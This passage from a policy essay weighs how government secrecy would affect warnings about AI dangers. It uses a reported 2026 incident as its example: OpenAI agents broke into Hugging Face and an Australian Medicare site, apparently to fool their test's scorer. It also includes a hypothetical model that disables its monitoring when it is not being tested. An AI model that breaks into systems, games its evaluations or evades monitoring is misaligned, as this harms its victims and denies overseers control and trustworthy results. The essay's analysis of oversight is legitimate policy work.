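Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a test, but they decided the test could continue. OpenAI later wrote that the managers responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' behavior. The public learned about these earlier signs only in August. The warning failed to reach the right people inside the company even though nobody had classified anything.

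The outside review corrected part of OpenAI's account. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to get the answers to their test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents had broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 in free use of its models. OpenAI chose the dates they could study, which ruled out the May events, and could remove any non-public information from their report. They said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of their drafting decisions. They stood by their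 findings, but an evaluator who depends on a company's permission might criticize it too gently.

### Which dates would have moved

If the agents had escaped from a classified government project instead, Hugging Face could still have published its warning on 16 July. It had detected the break-in itself, the evidence was on its own computers, and being attacked by a secret programme doesn't bind a company to classification rules. The Japanese scientists who analysed the ash from the *Lucky Dragon* were in a similar position.

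Secrecy would probably have pushed back most of the later dates too, though this is an inference. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July by comparing stolen login credentials. Staff on a classified project might have needed an official's permission to share what they had found. Hugging Face might eventually have identified the project on its own, because its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. But a secret project would presumably try to keep its name off its servers.

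The public admission of 21 July is the warning that secrecy would have been most likely to prevent. Officials could reasonably have argued that foreign governments would learn from it about a secret model that could break into a well-defended company. They could have privately helped Hugging Face repair its systems without telling anyone else who was responsible.

OpenAI's conference talk and technical report would probably have stayed secret too. METR and Redwood staff began work at OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after the company made the connection. Investigators without clearances could hardly have started so soon on a classified project, and they would have needed official approval to publish what they found.

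If the government had classified only its own tests and OpenAI had run this one privately, none of the dates would have had to change. But the agents escaped during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and President Trump's June order tells agencies to measure that ability in secret. If an agent escaped from one of the government's own tests, even the mildest form of secrecy could hide the explanation.

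Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said the incident showed that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business is sharing AI models, so he has a commercial reason to favour openness. But the company was also the victim of the incident, and it published a report that OpenAI could compare with its own evidence.

### Companies hide things too

Defenders of state control can fairly reply that private companies already conceal dangers even when nothing is classified. OpenAI took much longer to disclose a second break-in, at an Australian government website.

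On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old tests and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website, at an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day. These dates come from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that ministers gave the Australian parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes.

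The prime minister's office found out on 19 September. Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

The public therefore learned of the breach about six weeks after OpenAI did. The company was responsible for roughly four weeks of the delay and the government for the other two. On 18 September the Australian agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without "mutual agreement".

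This case also shows the limits of relying on victims to give warning, since a victim that doesn't notice an attack depends on the attacker to disclose it. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but Services Australia seems to have known nothing until OpenAI wrote to it. If OpenAI's work had been classified, the Australian public might still not know about the attack.

AI companies have also used contracts to keep employees quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million in shares. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in a public letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed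 down after press coverage.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, which is a problem for employees deciding whether to object.

These examples show that leaving AI to private companies doesn't guarantee early warnings. Still, Kokotajlo could publicly refuse to sign OpenAI's agreement, and the company could drop its demand once the story embarrassed it. But someone who refuses to sign a government secrecy agreement never gets access, and the Supreme Court has upheld such an agreement against a former CIA officer.

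### Trade secrets and classified secrets

A company can treat information as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and the company takes reasonable steps to protect it. Trade secrecy can cover much of AI research, but it is weaker than classification.

| | Trade secret | Classified information |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for an insider who discloses it | Dismissal and a lawsuit; up to ten years in prison for stealing it for someone's economic benefit, or 15 for helping a foreign government | Dismissal and loss of clearance; up to ten years in prison for each Espionage Act offence, without a public-interest defence |
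| How long it lasts | Until it loses its value or becomes generally known | Usually ten to 25 years, sometimes longer, even after a leak |
| Who can compel disclosure | Courts, Congress, and regulators and state attorneys general with the legal power to demand it | The president and agency heads can declassify it, and Congress can require declassification by law; courts often defer to the government |

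Motive matters much more in a trade secrets prosecution. An employee who warns a newspaper about a dangerous model without meaning to benefit anyone economically probably hasn't committed the federal crime of stealing a trade secret, though the company could still sue. Federal law also protects someone who confidentially gives a trade secret to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law, but that protection doesn't cover warnings about dangers that are legal.

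The biggest effect of secrecy would be that fewer people could demand the information. In the week OpenAI published its report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company about Hugging Face, and other states told it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If the files were classified, a company couldn't respond to a subpoena by giving them to state officials who lacked clearance. The state would have to ask the federal government, which might be running the project under investigation.

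Trade secrecy still leaves large gaps in what outsiders know. A subpoena is useful only to someone who knows what to ask for, and OpenAI's technical report left out the instructions its staff had given the agents. Forlini asked OpenAI about the omission but got no answer (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

### What Congress and inspectors would gain

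State control could give some overseers much better access than they have today. Inspectors general could demand an AI project's internal records without negotiating which dates they could study. Congressional committees could question the project's managers and threaten to cut its budget. At present, the government's testing programme is voluntary, and METR can examine a company's private records only if the company agrees.

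An inspector general with the right technical staff could have investigated the OpenAI agents' behaviour in May or June. But somebody would have had to tell the inspector, and the OpenAI employees who handled the June alert didn't think it was serious enough to stop the test. Public ownership alone wouldn't have changed that judgment. The inspector would also need better protection from dismissal than the inspectors general Trump removed in 2025 had.

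Congress could gain some of the same access without taking over the companies. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. It would also require them to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the catastrophic risks from using those models. The Act would improve on OpenAI's June proposal, which covered only incidents involving deployed models. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

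The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told reporters in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that the House could vote on a combined AI bill in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). His bill doesn't appear to have become law. It would also replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, so a weak final version could leave the public with less information than it gets now.

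Congress can also use subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 and that several of them have promised to investigate AI companies. From January, their committees could demand a private company's records and question its executives on television. They could also hold hearings on a classified project, but mostly behind closed doors, and members who heard something alarming might only be able to hint at it, as Senator Wyden did.

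## Ways to keep warnings possible under secrecy

A government that makes AI research secret could still leave room for warnings about it. By early December 2026, many proposals addressed how to check on AI companies, but few dealt with dangers that the government itself might want to hide.

### Sorting the secrets

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights and instructions for attacks that work. A secrecy law could protect those while requiring officials to disclose review thresholds, incidents, and short summaries of test results.

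In September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking for part of this. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), calls for the release of the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details" but accepts that officials may have good reasons to withhold some portions. Publishing the framework still wouldn't show how a model had performed. CBS News points out that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say who took part.

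Publishing this much would weaken security somewhat. A developer could aim just below a published threshold, and thieves might learn from a published failure which model is worth stealing. But such a rule would have suited the Green Run of 1949, because officials could have told the neighbours about the iodine while keeping the detection method secret.

A lot depends on who decides what to censor. The army's censors cut political warnings from the Franck Report along with possible military secrets. A narrow definition of what must be secret would probably fail to protect such warnings if an agency with something to hide applied it.

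### Who would inspect the companies

Brundage and his co-authors (2026) wrote in January that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether AI developers' safety claims are accurate. The accord that six companies signed with Trump in September provides for outside auditors. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each auditor would assess whether a company's safety controls work and report to an independent committee of the company's board. Those terms do not require the report to be shared with the government or the public.

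On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord, as CNA (2026) reports:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a process for controlling their models.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

A board committee has more power than an engineer's manager, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. An expert panel convened by California's governor suggested in November that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors instead, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel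 also wanted to license auditors and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

Mingyan Liu sets out the most detailed plan for classified testing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and applies it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. She wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't take money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources. She also wants the federal standards institute, NIST,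 to publish criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to models.

This would partly answer Representative Josh Gottheimer, who said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The centres are better equipped than most nonprofits, but they depend on contracts from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would probably be good at catching the NSA's technical errors but less good at exposing something the Pentagon wanted to keep quiet.

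*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper that circulated in November, would put federal examiners inside AI companies while they build their models. The paper names no author, and it is unclear who wrote it. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, much as federal examiners do at large banks. An examiner at OpenAI in June 2026 might have taken the early alert about its agents more seriously than the staff did. Within six months, agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to tell the government about known risks and serious incidents. They could face penalties for knowingly concealing them, but the paper proposes no similar penalties for officials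 who conceal a risk.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They prefer the SAFE AI Act but object that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act, unlike the original, would leave stronger state laws in place.

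| Plan | Who inspects | Who acts on the findings | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September accord | Auditor hired by the company | Committee of the company's board | Voluntary |
| Liu's proposal | Federally funded research centres | Cleared federal agencies | Proposal |
| November paper | Federal examiners inside companies | Federal government | Proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Department | Discussion draft |
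| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department | Introduced |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department | Revision announced |
| Gottheimer's American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA and Commerce Department | Introduced |

In all of these plans, a company's board or the executive branch decides what to do about a problem. That could work well when a company is hiding a danger from the government. But it would have done little about the plutonium injections, because the agency in charge of the files was hiding them.

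### A safety board outside the chain of command

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board offers a better model for dangers inside government programmes. The energy secretary must answer its recommendations in public. A similar board could examine classified AI models and publish its conclusions without the technical details.

Such a board might have revealed sooner that Hanford had released radioactive iodine or that doctors had injected patients with plutonium. It couldn't have settled whether to bomb Hiroshima without warning, a political and moral decision that officials had already considered.

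The board would be useful only if it kept its members. Trump's dismissals in 2025 disabled the privacy board, and courts may not let Congress protect the members of an AI board from being dismissed too. Congress could reduce this risk by having the board work for the legislature, as the Drell panel on nuclear weapons did. A legislative board could investigate and publish, but it probably couldn't give orders to the Pentagon.

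Every new inspector adds to the risk of a leak. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorized users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor. A board could reduce this risk by testing models on the developer's or the government's own computers and never taking a copy of the weights.

Inspection can help security too. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND compared four ways of getting AI companies to protect their models. They expected the best security from government-enforced standards, with in-person inspections, protection for whistleblowers and public disclosure of which companies break the rules. They also expected this system to cost the industry the most.

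### A protected route to Congress

An AI researcher on a classified contract may not be able to use the 1998 whistleblower law, because it covers only urgent concerns about intelligence activities. Congress could extend the law to any serious danger from a classified AI model, whichever agency funds the work. Congress could also extend it to former staff and contractors, as California's panel recommends for the state's own law, and let courts compensate people whose clearances an agency revokes in retaliation.

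Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that protection for AI whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports to Congress could win very large majorities. These measures might need that much support, since overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups demanded independent, compulsory audits as a minimum and listed whistleblower protection among further measures that deserved attention.

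It isn't obvious which legislators should receive the reports. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI, but Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The intelligence committees already have secure rooms and staff with security clearances, so sending the reports there would add the least risk of a leak.

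A better route for warnings to reach Congress might have helped in 1964, when Congress voted on the Tonkin Gulf Resolution without knowing about the secret raids. It wouldn't have ended the bulk collection of phone records, because the intelligence committees already knew about the program. When legislators already know about a danger, they would also need a quick way to publish a summary over an agency's objection.

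Compulsory incident reports would help only if the definitions were right. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after it receives a report of a serious incident, De Mooy explains. The AI Kill Switch Act, also proposed, covers incidents only if they happen outside "structured testing" and involve systems that a company offers to others. That bill was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, but its reporting rule apparently wouldn't have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released.

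### A defence for people who go public

Canada's secrecy law, the Law Commission's proposals in Britain and the Tshwane Principles all include versions of a public-interest defence. Under an American version, a court could acquit someone who revealed a serious danger from an AI model after trying the official channels, or without trying them if people were about to die. The defendant would have to show that they revealed only what people needed to understand the danger.

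Under such a rule, Edward Snowden might have successfully defended leaking the order for Verizon's phone records, but not the military files. Daniel Ellsberg would have had a good argument too, since he approached members of Congress and held back the volumes on peace negotiations. The defence wouldn't have restored either man's clearance, and few people would want to rely on a jury agreeing with them.

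This defence would harm security more than the other reforms would. The leaker would decide what to disclose, and a court would rule only afterwards, when nobody could take the secret back. Defendants would also ask to see secret files to prove their case, and prosecutors might drop some charges to avoid handing them over. The law could reduce the harm by excluding leaks of model weights and instructions for working attacks from the defence.

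### Deadlines and notice

Secrecy about a safety finding could end automatically on a fixed date unless someone justified an extension. Existing time limits have often failed because agencies review old records instead of releasing them automatically, and can keep renewing secrecy orders on inventions. An expiry rule for AI would need a much shorter time limit, and someone outside the agency would have to approve extensions.

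Under such a rule, the Atomic Energy Commission would have had to explain to an outsider in the late 1940s why the plutonium reports were still secret. Its main reasons were to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, so it might well have failed to persuade the outsider. But some faults take years to fix, and publishing a weakness in a model that still runs on military networks could help an attacker. An outside reviewer would sometimes have to agree to more delay.

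People in danger often need a warning before a secret expires. If a secret AI agent broke into a hospital's network, officials could tell the hospital what the agent had accessed and which passwords to change, without naming the model. A duty to notify victims within days would have helped Services Australia, which learned of its break-in weeks after OpenAI did. At Trinity, a warning on the day of the test could have got the Ratliff family out of the fallout.

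Notifying people can also endanger them, as the British government feared it would for the Afghans on the leaked list. A judge or safety board could allow a delay in such a case, but should have to reconsider it every few weeks, with access to evidence that doesn't come only from the ministry that made the mistake.

### A cleared engineer's report

Suppose an engineer with a security clearance works on a classified Pentagon contract at an AI company. She finds that a model behaves well when it detects a test, but at other times tries to switch off the software that monitors it. The company also sells a civilian product built from the same underlying model.

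Under the present rules, her memo about the fault is classified because it summarises classified results. Her manager can read it if he has the clearance and a need to know. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a safety decision in an unclassified case at the company could go to its Safety Advisory Group and come under the oversight of a board committee. Her classified memo can't go to anyone without a clearance, and the board members and the new outside auditor might not have one.

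If her managers do nothing, she can go to an inspector general. If the work counts as an intelligence activity and the inspector finds her complaint credible, the intelligence committees should get it within about three weeks. If the model runs an ordinary military system, she may have to rely on the inspector's investigation alone. Either way, she still can't explain the fault to the civilian product's customers or to the uncleared colleagues who maintain it. If the agency revokes her clearance, it can reject the inspector's advice to restore it.

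A safety board and a deadline on secrecy would help her most, because each could get a warning to the public without her breaking the law. She could send the board the same memo directly. Its staff could demand access to the model, repeat her tests and recommend a repair, and the defence secretary would have to respond in public. Readers of the published version might learn only that a military model had evaded its monitoring and that related civilian models needed checking. The board could also tell the company's civilian team what to look for. The warning would still depend on the board having enough members and good engineers.

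With a deadline, her finding might stay secret for, say, 90 days unless an outside reviewer extended the period. A summary would then come out even if the company had dismissed her. The notice rule would require officials to warn the civilian team much sooner. But the secrecy period would start only when somebody recorded the problem as a safety finding, and a manager could avoid that by calling it an ordinary software bug. The engineer would then need the board to overrule him, so the two reforms would work better together.

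### Spies and partisans

People can misuse any exception to secrecy. A spy could pose as a worried engineer, a political opponent could release a frightening test result just before an election, and an employee with a grudge could call an ordinary dispute a safety problem.

The danger from spies is smallest when warnings go to people with clearances. A spy gains nothing by giving secrets to officials who are allowed to have them, and Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to Moscow without the help of a whistleblower law. The risk comes mainly from employing more inspectors and publishing more findings, so it would help to keep the staff small and review each summary before publication. That review should have a deadline, or an agency could block the summary by never finishing the review.

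Partisan misuse is harder to prevent. The complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine went to committees that included his political opponents, and he was bound to see it as an attack. But the White House's record of the call let people check the central claim. A claim about an AI model can be easier to check, because other cleared testers can try to reproduce the behaviour. Checking protects better against false reports than against true ones chosen for their political effect. A bipartisan board could at least publish the context, such as whether other models had the same fault and whether the developer had already fixed it.
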